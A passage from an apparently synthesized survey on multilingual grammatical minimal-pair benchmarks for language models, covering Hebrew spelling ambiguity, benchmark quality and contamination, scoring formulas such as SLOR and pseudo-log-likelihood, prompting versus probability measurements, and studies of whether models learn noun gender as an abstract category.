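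Syncretism removes some words from a test because their right and wrong forms are the same. Spelling can make forms identical even when they sound different. Hebrew writers normally leave out vowel signs, so forms that differ only in their vowels look the same. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2024), in *MRL Parsing Without Tears*, give the example of a definite article ("the") that shows only in the vowels. *Do Pretrained Contextual Language Models Distinguish between Hebrew Homograph Analyses?* (2024) treats spellings shared by several grammatical forms as one of three main types of ambiguity in Hebrew text.

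Hebrew spelling can also hide gender. The verb "swims" is *soxe* with a masculine subject and *soxa* with a feminine one, but both are spelled שוחה. CLAMS can use this verb to test number, because the plural *soxim* is spelled differently. But a gender pair would consist of two identical sentences, so the model would give them equal probabilities and fail the pair. Designers therefore have to limit a Hebrew gender test to verbs whose spelling shows the difference.

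### Unequal words and unequal sentences

Translating a test changes its vocabulary. When an English noun had two good translations, Mueller and colleagues used both, but they kept only the most frequent translation of each verb. They replaced words that had no translation or were missing from a model's vocabulary. As a result, the number of pairs differs between languages. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, CLAMS has a third as many pairs in Hebrew (5,600) as in English.

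The replacements also differ in how common they are, which can affect scores. On MultiBLiMP, Jumelet and colleagues found that the lower the probability a model assigned to the grammatical sentence, the smaller its preference for that sentence over the ungrammatical one. A gap in scores between two languages may therefore come partly from rarer words in one of the tests.

In the paper introducing *RuBLiMP*, a Russian benchmark of 45,000 sentence pairs, Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) examined the Russian part of CLAMS. Its roughly 40,000 grammatical sentences contain only 126 different words. By their count, 20% of its pairs are semantically implausible, 15% do not isolate the rule they are meant to test, and 5% contain unnatural repetition. Without a similar review of the other four languages in CLAMS, it is hard to tell how much of a difference between Russian and French scores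 comes from the quality of the sentences.

Sentences from treebanks are more varied but harder to control. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses the English parts of both tests and notes that MultiBLiMP has far fewer pairs. Word frequency and common word combinations also make accuracy estimates on MultiBLiMP less stable.

The problem is greatest in languages with very small treebanks. MultiBLiMP has only seven pairs in Gujarati, so one error lowers the score by 14 percentage points. All the models in the published results score 100% there. In Tupinambá, a language of Brazil, the test has nine pairs, and no model gets more than one right. A model that guessed at random would do that badly only about 2% of the time. Either the models consistently give the wrong form a higher probability or the pairs are faulty, and nine pairs are too few to tell which.

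The choice of sentences can also matter in a large test. Başar and Bisazza (2026) studied a Turkish minimal-pair benchmark and found that an uneven mix of morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, may significantly influence its results.

Taktasheva and colleagues ran multilingual models on several benchmarks and compared the models' agreement scores within each language. The scores differed between benchmarks by up to 15 percentage points in English, 20 in Chinese and 35 in Russian. A ten-point gap between two languages tested on different benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the grammar of one better than the other.

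*Apples to Apples?* recommends balanced sets of parallel sentences, with the same content and annotation scheme in each language. Each language would then have the same number of sentences on the same topics, but the grammar would still differ, and translators would again have to translate constructions that some of the languages lack.

### Too many related languages

Indo-European languages, the family that includes French, Russian and Urdu, make up a large share of MultiBLiMP. Jumelet and colleagues say this is because Universal Dependencies has more treebanks for these languages and because agreement between subjects and verbs is more common in them. CLAMS has the same bias on a smaller scale. Four of its five languages are Indo-European, and the fifth, Modern Hebrew, has a syntax influenced by European languages.

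An average over such a sample gives related languages a large weight. Success in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese is weaker evidence of a model's general ability than success in three unrelated languages. The bias also limits what the tests can show about large gender systems like those of the Niger-Congo family.

### Test sentences in the training data

A model may prefer a correct sentence because it saw that exact sentence in training but not the incorrect version, which a program generated for the test. Universal Dependencies is public and takes much of its text from sources that developers also use for training, such as news and Wikipedia. The overlap with training data can differ between languages, and so can its effect on scores.

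Taktasheva and colleagues tried to remove such sentences from their benchmark. They could not search the training data of all 25 models they planned to test, so they used Min-K% Prob, a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. It assumes that a sentence from the training data is less likely to contain very improbable tokens. With K set to 60, the method averages the log probabilities of the least probable 60% of the tokens in a sentence. A high average suggests the sentence was in the training data.

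The team calculated this value for every candidate sentence and every model. For each type of pair, they looked for a threshold that left 1,000 sentences that none of the models appeared to have seen. Most models were less accurate on the filtered pairs than on a random sample of unfiltered ones, by 2.9 to 12 percentage points depending on the model and the value of K. Two models did slightly better on the filtered pairs, but both were close to chance.

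The drop reflects more than memorization. As Taktasheva and colleagues acknowledge, the method may favour sentences with rare words, which are harder whether or not a model has seen them. It can also miss sentences that were in the training data. The filter applies only to the 25 models they used, although others can rerun it for newer ones. Filtering only one language also makes comparison across languages harder, because a filtered Russian test may look more difficult than an unfiltered French one even if a model knows both languages equally well.

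Even the newly written sentences of CLAMS have been public since 2020, so later models may have read them.

### What native speakers check

Native speakers can catch faulty pairs, but the share of pairs they check varies widely between tests. Warstadt and colleagues had people judge five pairs from each of BLiMP's 67 sets, which is 0.5% of the benchmark. For *QFrBLiMP*, a test of Quebec French, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) had the same twelve students judge every pair.

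| Test | What people judged | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues (English) | Which sentence is acceptable, in 335 pairs | 20 judgments per pair | The majority agreed with the label in 96.4% of pairs |
| Taktasheva and colleagues (Russian) | Whether the pair isolates the intended error, in 2,350 pairs | 20 linguistics students in total | 94.35% of pairs were plausible |
| Beauchemin and colleagues (Quebec French) | Which sentence is grammatical, in all 1,761 pairs | 12 students | On average, 86.31% of votes matched the majority |
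| *BLiMP-RO* (Romanian) | Which sentence is more natural, in about 500 hand-written items | 50 to 56 speakers per item | Speakers chose the grammatical sentence in 96% of trials |

These percentages measure different things. The English and Romanian figures compare people's choices with the intended answer, but the English one counts majority choices and the Romanian one counts individual choices. The Russian figure concerns the design of the pairs. The Quebec figure measures how much the judges agreed with each other, so it would be 100% even for a pair where all twelve judges rejected the sentence labelled correct.

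*BLiMP-RO* reports that two other benchmarks, the Dutch BLiMP-NL and TurBLiMP, collected ratings on a scale, which show how acceptable people find each sentence as well as which one they prefer. MultiBLiMP had only spot checks, and *BLiMP-RO* notes that native speakers have not validated MultiBLiMP's 2,056 Romanian pairs.

Human accuracy also affects how to interpret a model's score. Individual judges chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time on BLiMP and 96% of the time on the Romanian items. A model that scored 90% on both would be slightly above the human level on BLiMP and clearly below it on the Romanian items.

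### Whose grammar counts as correct?

Beauchemin and colleagues took their sentences from the *Banque de dépannage linguistique*, an online language guide. The Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), a public body that advises on correct French in Quebec, publishes the guide. Its 2,667 articles show recommended sentences in green and errors in red, and the researchers turned these into minimal pairs.

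The guide is prescriptive, meaning it tells people how to write. Linguists more often call a sentence ungrammatical because native speakers reject it. The two standards can conflict. One article advises against *La loi fédérale, incluant les lois provinciales* ("Federal law, including provincial laws") because federal law does not include provincial laws. It recommends *tout comme les lois provinciales* ("just like provincial laws") instead. This corrects the sentence's meaning more than its grammar.

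The twelve judges agreed more on some rules than on others. On average, 96.08% of votes matched the majority for the choice between the verb endings *-é* and *-er*, 88.25% for adjective agreement and 86.51% for past participle agreement. The lowest figure was 69.84%, or about eight votes to four, for prepositions left without a following noun. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that such rules may be more subjective or need clearer definitions. The judges may also have disagreed because some speakers use the forms the guide rejects. A model trained on those speakers' writing would then lose points for reproducing their usage accurately.

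Official norms also differ between countries, including on gender. According to Beauchemin and colleagues, Quebec accepts both *autrice* and *auteure* as the feminine of *auteur* ("author"), while France accepts only *auteure*. A pair that marked *autrice* as an error would follow France's norm but contradict Quebec's.

Some designers state which norm they follow. Warstadt and colleagues specify "mainstream American English", and *BLiMP-RO* separates 20 items in which both sentences are grammatical but speakers should prefer one. In MultiBLiMP, the norm depends on the choice of texts. Jumelet and colleagues left out a treebank of nonstandard Romanian, another of a Romanian dialect and a collection of texts by learners of Italian, so forms that occur mainly in such texts were less likely to count as correct.

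## How should a model's preference be scored?

Even when a pair is well made and speakers agree on the correct sentence, the result depends on how researchers turn a model's probabilities into a score. The same model can pass a pair under one formula and fail it under another. Some researchers ask the model which sentence is correct instead of using its probabilities, and this can also change the result.

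### Whole sentences and single words

In a left-to-right model, the log probability of a sentence s with n tokens is the sum

log P(s) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher total log probability. The alternative is to compare only the surprisal of the target word, such as *importantes* versus *importants*. The two methods usually agree when the target follows its controller, but they can disagree when the target comes first.

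An example is *Où est passée la robe ?* ("Where has the dress gone?") and the ungrammatical *Où est passé la robe ?* Suppose that after *Où est* a model gives *passé* a probability of 0.02 and *passée* 0.01. Surprisal at the participle then favours the wrong sentence by 1 bit, because the noun that requires the feminine form comes later. Suppose also that *la robe* has a probability of 0.0005 after *passée* and 0.0001 after *passé*. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.000005 for the correct sentence and 0.000002 for the wrong one, so the whole-sentence comparison favours the correct one by about 1.3 bits. Jumelet and colleagues scored whole sentences because that measure works whether the subject comes before or after the verb.

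The probability of a sentence also depends on what it is about. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with the eight strings that combine *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Only *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge* are grammatical. People write about one moon much more often than about several, so an ungrammatical string about one moon could be more probable than *The moons emerge*. Minimal pairs reduce this problem because both sentences express the same message.

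### The size of the gap

Because accuracy ignores the size of the gap, Jumelet and colleagues also report the average log-probability difference:

Δ = average of [ln P(grammatical sentence) − ln P(ungrammatical sentence)]

Accuracy and Δ can lead to opposite conclusions. If a model passes nine pairs by 0.1 each and fails the tenth by 5, its accuracy is 90%, but Δ is (0.9 − 5)/10 = −0.41. Δ is a poor replacement for accuracy because a few extreme pairs can dominate the average.

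The difference for a single pair does help show how secure a correct answer is. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the median difference was 5.0 for pairs that the base version passed but the post-trained version failed, and 8.0 for pairs that both versions passed.

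### Length and word frequency

Every extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. The two sentences of a minimal pair normally have the same number of words, but the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split one target word into more tokens than the other. A common adjustment is to divide log P(s) by the number of tokens.

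Another is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which also adjusts for word frequency:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)] / n

Pᵤ(s) is the probability the sentence would have if its tokens appeared independently, each at its overall frequency. Subtracting its logarithm keeps a sentence from scoring badly just because its words are rare. *BLiMP-RO*, which uses SLOR for its Romanian pairs, cites a comparison in which SLOR predicted people's ratings better than other whole-sentence scores. The formula needs token frequencies, but developers rarely publish their training text, so for existing models *BLiMP-RO* estimated the frequencies from Romanian Wikipedia and a sample of web text.

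The French pair *La décision est prudente* ("The decision is prudent") and *La décision est prudent* shows how these formulas can disagree. Suppose that a tokenizer keeps *prudent* whole but splits *prudente* into *prudent* and *e*. The following values are invented, with logarithms to base 2:

| Token | Log probability in context | Log overall frequency |
|---|---|---|
| *La* | −4 | −8 |
| *décision* | −8 | −14 |
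| *est* | −3 | −7 |
| *prudent* | −7 | −18 |
| *e* (correct sentence only) | −2 | −10 |
| Full stop after *prudente* | −1 | −5 |
| Full stop after *prudent* | −2 | −5 |

The correct sentence has six tokens and a log probability of −25. The wrong one has five tokens and a log probability of −24.

| Score | *prudente* (correct) | *prudent* (wrong) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −25 | −24 | Wrong sentence |
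| Log probability per token | −4.17 | −4.80 | Correct sentence |
| SLOR | (−25 + 62)/6 = 6.17 | (−24 + 52)/5 = 5.60 | Correct sentence |
| SLOR if the log frequency of *e* is −6 | (−25 + 58)/6 = 5.50 | (−24 + 52)/5 = 5.60 | Wrong sentence |

Dividing by length can change which sentence scores higher. This model gives the wrong sentence twice the probability of the correct one. The correct sentence scores higher per token only because its last two tokens are easy to predict, which raises its average. The SLOR result depends on how often the piece *e* occurs in other words, which is unrelated to the gender of *décision*.

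Surprisal at the target word would be even worse here, because the model could never pass. The probability of *prudente* is P(*prudent*) × P(*e* | *prudent*), which cannot be higher than P(*prudent*). The token *prudent* can begin either word, so its probability includes the cases where *e* follows. A fair comparison has to include the next token, which shows whether the word has ended.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) measured the effect of length on real scores. It tested 19 open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs. Most pairs came from templates, and the rest came from lists of common errors. The table gives average accuracy across the models.

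| What the pairs test | Pairs | Log probability | Log probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 300 | 95.1% | 88.6% |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 86.9% | 82.2% |
| Form of a noun after a numeral | 300 | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| Case required by a verb | 60 | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Expressions copied from Russian | 184 | 77.3% | 64.9% |
| Vocative | 300 | 15.3% | 32.3% |

The adjective pairs contain errors in gender, number or case, and the study doesn't separate them. Dividing scores by length lowered accuracy on everything except the vocative, the form that Ukrainian speakers use to address someone. Standard Ukrainian requires the vocative in *Олеже, зайди* ("Oleh, come in"), but most models preferred the basic form of the name, *Олег*. Vocative forms average 0.46 tokens longer than basic forms, which explains part of the low accuracy on the vocative. Length cannot explain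 all of it, because average accuracy stayed well below chance after the adjustment.

The formula made a large difference, though, for Lapa 12B, a version of Gemma 3 with further training on Ukrainian. It scored 56% on the vocative by total log probability and 95% per token. Depending on the formula, a reader could conclude that the model barely knows the rule or that it has almost mastered it. Researchers should report both scores unless the two sentences have the same number of tokens, in which case dividing by length cannot change the result.

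### Masked models

BERT and other masked models predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so they don't directly give the probability of a sentence. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) hid only the target word and compared the scores of its two forms. For example, given *the game that the guard hates ___ bad*, BERT passes if it scores *is* above *are*.

The words after the gap can reveal the correct verb form. Goldberg left out natural sentences with *is* or *are* because a noun after the verb often has the same number as the subject. Mueller and colleagues point out that punctuation can also help: in *the farmers that the lawyer likes smile*, a full stop right after the gap may show that the missing verb belongs to *farmers*. An LSTM scores the verb before processing the full stop, so its score is not directly comparable with BERT's.

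Goldberg's method also works only if both forms are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. He discarded 23,368 of Marvin and Linzen's 152,300 pairs because they contained *swims* or *admires*, which are not single tokens. The loss was worse for multilingual BERT on CLAMS, where five of the 35 cells in the published table of number-agreement accuracy are empty, including the one for long coordination in Russian.

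Some of the other cells are based on very few pairs. The Hebrew score for simple agreement is 70%, but only 20 pairs were left, of which the model got 14 right. Random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. The remaining verbs are also unrepresentative, since usually only common words have their own token. A French gender test would lose every adjective like *prudente* in the example above.

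*Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) scores the whole sentence instead. It makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy and adds up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens. The result is the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(tᵢ | all the other tokens in s)

The method can handle split words and pairs that differ in more than one place. But *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) explains that PLL is only a score, not the probability of a sentence, because masked models are not designed to calculate that probability. In *La robe est bleue*, PLL counts both how well *robe* helps predict *bleue* and how well *bleue* helps predict *robe*.

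Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that PLL gives inflated scores to split words. If the tokenizer splits *prudente*, the model sees *e* when it predicts *prudent*, and *prudent* when it predicts *e*. Each piece makes the other easier to guess. Their correction hides the later pieces of the same word as well:

| Piece to predict | Original PLL | Corrected PLL |
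|---|---|---|
| *prudent* | *La décision est ___ e.* | *La décision est ___ ___.* |
| *e* | *La décision est prudent ___.* | *La décision est prudent ___.* |

The corrected scores correlate better with those of left-to-right models, and the choice between the original and corrected PLL affects results even on BLiMP. In a gender test, the original PLL could favour *prudente* because the tokenizer splits it, even if the model has not learned that *décision* is feminine.

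### The dispute over prompting

A researcher can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists have long done with people. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with uncommon constructions and concluded that it lacked understanding even of frequent words. In a second study that year, Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada tested three models and, according to Chen and Jumelet, found accuracy near chance and a tendency to answer yes. Dentella and her co-authors argue that researchers should judge models by the same methods they use for people.

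*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) objects that asking a model a question tests more than its grammar. The model must also understand the question and report its judgment in the requested form. Researchers can take this ability for granted in adults but not in a language model. For example, a model may give *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*, yet answer wrongly when someone quotes the phrase and asks which word is likely to come next.

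Hu and Levy compared the two approaches on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The grammar tests used 735 pairs of English sentences. For each pair, they compared the sentences' probabilities, asked the model about each sentence separately, and asked it which of the two was better. They worded each question in three ways. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the highest accuracy. Asking about both sentences together worked better than asking about each one alone. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt cannot show that a model lacks a grammatical rule.

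Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison with 21 newer open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 English pairs and eight prompts. When a prompt showed both sentences, they asked it twice, swapping the order, and averaged the model's preference:

Δ prompt = ½ [(log P("1" | order 1) − log P("2" | order 1)) + (log P("2" | order 2) − log P("1" | order 2))]

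Here the correct sentence is number 1 in the first order and number 2 in the second. A positive value means the model prefers the correct sentence.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, but larger models were more accurate when prompted. Hu and Levy's finding that probabilities give better results therefore doesn't extend to large models. The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

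Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reveal its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. The study found no such advantage. Prompted answers contain information about grammar, but they are not reports of the probabilities the model uses to write text. Dentella and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about how well the models judge sentences, and learning which forms they tend to produce requires a separate test.

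### When the order of the options decides the answer

Babarytskyi and colleagues also prompted the models in their Ukrainian study. They labelled the two sentences A and B, asked in Ukrainian which one followed the standard language, then swapped the sentences and asked again. They define order consistency as the share of pairs for which a model chooses the same sentence both times. Random choices would give about 50%. The average was 24%, and ten of the 19 models were below 5%, so those ten almost always chose the same letter.

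Prompted accuracy can be evidence of grammatical knowledge even when consistency is low, although Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that little can be learned from it in that case. Their example is the base version of Gemma 3 12B, which had a prompted accuracy of 84.6% but a consistency of only 19%. They computed accuracy by averaging the model's preference over the two orders, as Song and colleagues did. Suppose that a model favours the letter A by 5 and the correct sentence by 0.5. Its preference for the correct sentence is 5.5 when that sentence is A and −4.5 when it is B. The model answers A both times, but the average is 0.5, so the pair counts as correct. A constant preference for one letter cancels out in the average and would by itself leave accuracy near 50%. The 84.6% therefore suggests that the model has information about the norm, although someone who asked once and read the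 answer would usually just get the letter it favours.

Only four models, all post-trained, exceeded the 60% consistency threshold the researchers had set in advance. For three of them, accuracy did not differ significantly between probabilities and prompts. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, was more accurate on probabilities. It gave the correct sentence a higher probability but answered the prompt wrongly on 10.4% of pairs, and did the reverse on 6.9%.

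### Four scoring methods in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet extended the comparison to a version of MultiBLiMP with 121,305 pairs. They tested base and post-trained models from six open families and scored each pair in four ways. The first compared the probabilities of the two sentences on their own. The second and third added a short cue before each sentence, such as "The following is a sentence in German", in English for the second and in the language of the test for the third. For the fourth, they asked the model in English which sentence was grammatically correct and required it to answer 1 or 2.

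The table shows average accuracy for the largest model from each family, with every language counted equally. It combines number, person and gender agreement.

| Method | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Sentence probability after an English cue | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| Sentence probability after a cue in the test language | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Direct question | 70.1% | 69.6% |

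The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models. By sentence probability, the post-trained Llama 3 8B scored 79.2% and Gemma 4 31B 76.1%. When asked directly, Llama scored 57.3% and Gemma 82.3%. Part of Llama's low score may come from a preference for one option. Chen and Jumelet varied the position of the correct sentence across the benchmark but asked about each pair in only one order. A model that always answers 1 would therefore score about 50%, regardless of its grammatical ability.

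The gap between the two methods also depends on the language. In the seven languages with the most web text, sentence probability beat the direct question by 22.8 percentage points for the post-trained Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and by 3.8 points for the one with 27 billion. In the 36 languages with the least web text, the gaps at the same sizes were 3.5 and 4.7 points. Accuracy by sentence probability was already low in those languages, so the direct question could not score much lower.

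Cues in the test language helped most in languages with little web text. Chen and Jumelet take this as a sign that the models have grammatical knowledge that sentence probabilities alone don't reveal. A simpler explanation is that the cue identifies the test language for the model. Among base models, the English cue raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and the cue in the test language by 2.1, so most of the average benefit doesn't depend on the language of the cue.

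### Models that return only text

Researchers can calculate sentence probabilities only if they have the model itself or its provider supplies token probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested only open models for this reason, and could not determine whether large closed models make the same vocative errors.

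If a commercial model returns only text, testers cannot use any of the formulas above. They also cannot average the log probabilities of the answers 1 and 2, which is how Song and colleagues cancelled the effect of order. They can still ask about every pair in both orders, repeat each question and report how often the answer changes. Consistently correct choices are good evidence that the model can recognize the rule. Wrong or inconsistent answers are harder to interpret, because the cause may be the question rather than the grammar.

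Another option is to have the model complete the same sentence many times and count the forms it produces. With the earlier probabilities of 0.03 for *importantes* and 0.01 for *importants*, 1,000 completions would contain about 30 of the first and 10 of the second. This measures what the model writes, but it takes many completions per pair, and the instruction to complete the sentence may change the probabilities.

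## Do language models learn noun gender as an abstract category?

A model that prefers *la table est verte* ("the table is green") to *la table est vert* may have stored which word forms tend to occur together, such as *la* with *table* and *table* with *verte*. Or it may treat *table* as a member of a feminine class and use that class to choose every article, adjective, participle and pronoun that goes with the noun. In the second case, gender would be an abstract category that isn't tied to particular word pairs or to a single construction.

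A model could learn either word pairs or an abstract gender class from the same training text, but the two differ in how far they generalize. A model that had only stored word pairs would do badly on combinations missing from its training text. After seeing a new noun with *la*, it would have no basis for preferring *verte* to *vert*, whereas a model with a feminine class would need only that one clue to the noun's gender. To test for this difference, researchers have put other words between the noun and the word that must agree with it, added attractors (nouns of a different gender) and taught models new nouns.

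### Articles at a distance from their nouns

In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained models to predict text one letter at a time, with no list of words. They trained the German models on 819 million words of Wikipedia with the spaces removed. They then tested the models on 4,581 nouns from a UD treebank, pairing each noun with all three articles, as in *der sehr rote Baum*, *die sehr rote Baum* and *das sehr rote Baum* ("the very red tree"). The adjective ends in *-e* after all three articles, so only the noun shows that *der* is correct. A model passes if it gives the correct phrase the highest probability.

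Chance accuracy is 33% because there are three options. About half the nouns were feminine, so Hahn and Baroni averaged the accuracy over the three genders so that a model that always picks *die* would still score 33%. They also put a full stop before and after each phrase. Without the second one, a model reading letter by letter couldn't tell whether *Baum* was a whole word or the start of *Baumwolle* ("cotton"), which is feminine.

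For comparison, a simple baseline picked whichever article most often came before the rest of the phrase in the training text. When the article stood next to the noun, this baseline did about as well as the letter-based LSTM. When an adjective came between them, the baseline fell to chance, but the LSTM could still track the agreement, even with two adverbs added. A simpler recurrent network without the LSTM's memory mechanism also dropped to chance as the distance grew.

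So the LSTM had learned more than which words appear next to each other. It could still have stored a looser association between *der* and *Baum* from phrases like *der alte Baum* ("the old tree"). A test that uses only articles also can't show whether the model applies the same knowledge to other targets.

The Italian version is easier to pass without any stored gender, because the nouns end in *-o* or *-a* and a model could match *il* with a final *-o*. The test contrasts *il congeniale candidato* ("the congenial candidate", masculine) with *la congeniale candidato*, and likewise for the feminine *candidata*. The LSTM got 93.1% right on 15,005 pairs whose adjective-noun combinations never occurred in the training text. It scored 99.5% on 88 pairs that had no noun, such as *il meno alieno* ("the less alien one") and *il meno aliena*.

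### Adjectives with a competing noun

In their 2022 study, Sukumaran and colleagues moved from articles to French adjectives and participles. They trained an LSTM on 80 million words of French Wikipedia and tested it with 40 nouns. Adding up to 11 gender-neutral words between the noun and its target did not lower accuracy. Attractors did, as the results for sentences with at most two such words show:

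| Sentence type | Adjective, singular | Adjective, plural | Participle, singular | Participle, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attractor | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Attractor with the other gender, same number | 91% | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Attractor with the other gender and other number | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |

A model that copied the gender of the nearest noun would have scored zero in the last two rows, so this LSTM usually found the noun that determines agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues take the lower plural scores in the middle row as a sign that the model relies on the article. In *la robe avec le sac est bleue*, *la* shows that *robe* is feminine, but the plural *les* is the same for both genders.

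The model can't be relying only on articles, because it scored 99% and 100% on plural sentences without attractors, where only the noun shows the gender. The bottom row is also hard to explain by articles alone. In *les robes avec le sac sont bleues*, the only article that shows gender is *le*, which belongs to *sac* rather than *robes*. The model still did better there than on *les robes avec les sacs sont bleues*, probably because the difference in number helped it link the plural adjective to *robes*.

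All 40 nouns were familiar words, though, and many of them may have appeared in the training text with the same adjectives used in the test. Testing the model on nouns that don't occur in the training text removes that possibility.

### Teaching a model a new noun

Psychologists have long tested children with made-up words, and children as young as three can learn a new noun's gender from its article. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, adapted this method to test an LSTM and a small transformer. They trained both on the same 80 million words of French, with each word as a single token.

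They first checked that the models could handle gender. On 20 masculine and 20 feminine nouns that each occurred at least 50 times in the training text, the LSTM scored 96.4% and the transformer 91.6%. The transformer's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points as the number of words between noun and target rose from zero to six. Another version of the transformer, trained with a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights), had almost the same perplexity but scored only 82.5%.

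A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, the word's embedding. To make a new noun, Sukumaran and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* ("bracelet", masculine):

x(new noun) = ½ x(*bague*) + ½ x(*bracelet*)

They made 20 nouns in this way and put each in the place of the rarest word in the vocabulary. Before any training on these nouns, the LSTM treated ten as feminine and ten as masculine. They then trained the models for a single step on one to ten sentences that showed the noun's gender. This step changed only the embeddings, so the rest of the network had to apply the agreement rules it already had.

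Each of the four conditions tested the noun with a different kind of target from the one in the learning sentences. The table gives the feminine examples.

| Condition | Learning sentence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Article: *j'ai vu **la** [noun]* ("I saw the [noun]") | Adjective: *je ne vois pas de [noun] **verte*** or ***vert*** ("I don't see a green [noun]") |
| B | Article, as in A | Participle: *je ne vois pas de [noun] **fixée*** or ***fixé*** ("I don't see a fixed [noun]") |
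| C | Adjective: *je vois l'[noun] **noire*** ("I see the black [noun]") | Relative pronoun: *je vois l'[noun] sur **laquelle*** or ***lequel*** ("I see the [noun] on which") |
| D | Participle: *je vois l'[noun] **brisée*** ("I see the broken [noun]") | Relative pronoun, as in C |

The short article *l'* is the same for both genders, so in C and D only the adjective or participle reveals the gender. After one example, the LSTM's accuracy was as follows:

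| Condition | Noun learned as feminine | Noun learned as masculine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| B | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| C | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| D | 95.6% | 92.5% |

With five to ten examples, the LSTM reached up to 99% for both genders in conditions C and D. The transformer learned more slowly. After five examples, it reached 88.6% for feminine and 98.0% for masculine nouns in the conditions with articles, and about 94% in C and D. Neither model improved much after ten examples.

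These results are hard to explain by stored word pairs. The model had never been shown the new noun with *verte* or *laquelle*, but it usually chose the right form after one sentence that paired the noun with a different target.

However, each noun was a blend of two real ones, so it was not entirely new. Learning from feminine examples moved the noun's embedding towards that of the feminine noun in the blend, and masculine examples moved it the other way. A new noun that ends up closer to *bague* may behave as feminine because the model treats it like *bague*, rather than because the model has assigned it to a class that covers all feminine nouns. As a stricter test, Sukumaran and colleagues suggest removing the gender information from an embedding before the learning starts.

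It is also unclear whether the models attach gender to the noun itself. The training step changed the embeddings of other words too. In the transformer, the embedding of *le* changed noticeably even when the learning sentences were feminine and did not contain *le*, while the embedding of *la*, a more frequent word, changed little. Sukumaran and colleagues take this as a hint that the transformer groups nouns, articles and adjectives by gender, instead of treating gender as a property of the noun that the other words agree with.

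The arithmetic of training offers a duller explanation. These models use the same embeddings to read words and to predict them. For each prediction, the size of the change to a candidate word's embedding depends on

p(word) − y(word)

where p is the probability the model gave the word, and y is 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for all others. If the transformer expected *le* after *je vois*, the step would push *le* down although the sentence never used it. The change would then reflect an expectation of masculine articles and say little about where gender is stored. Allowing only the new noun's embedding to change, as Sukumaran and colleagues propose for future work, would help to settle this.

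### What a noun's ending can add

Because these models read each word as one unit, they could not use a noun's ending as a clue to its gender, as human speakers can. *Lost in Translation?*, a 2026 study of how gender shifted between Latin and Occitan, notes that nouns in *-a* are typically feminine, with exceptions such as the Greek loanword *propheta* ("prophet"). For Latvian loanwords, *Fixed Suffix Dependency Ratio* (2026) distinguishes nouns whose suffix determines their gender from nouns that receive a default gender.

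A current model that splits words into subword tokens could also infer a new noun's gender from its ending. Tests with invented nouns don't necessarily measure whether it does. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gave models invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish and balanced them for gender, but asked only for the plural. A test of gender would have to make the model supply an article or adjective. Pairing a typically masculine ending with a feminine article in the sentence that introduces the noun would show which clue the model follows.

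### Why masculine nouns do better

In the 2024 French study, the LSTM was 4.4 percentage points less accurate on known feminine nouns than on known masculine nouns, and the transformer was 4.2 points less accurate. For new nouns in condition A, the LSTM's gap after one example was 14 points.

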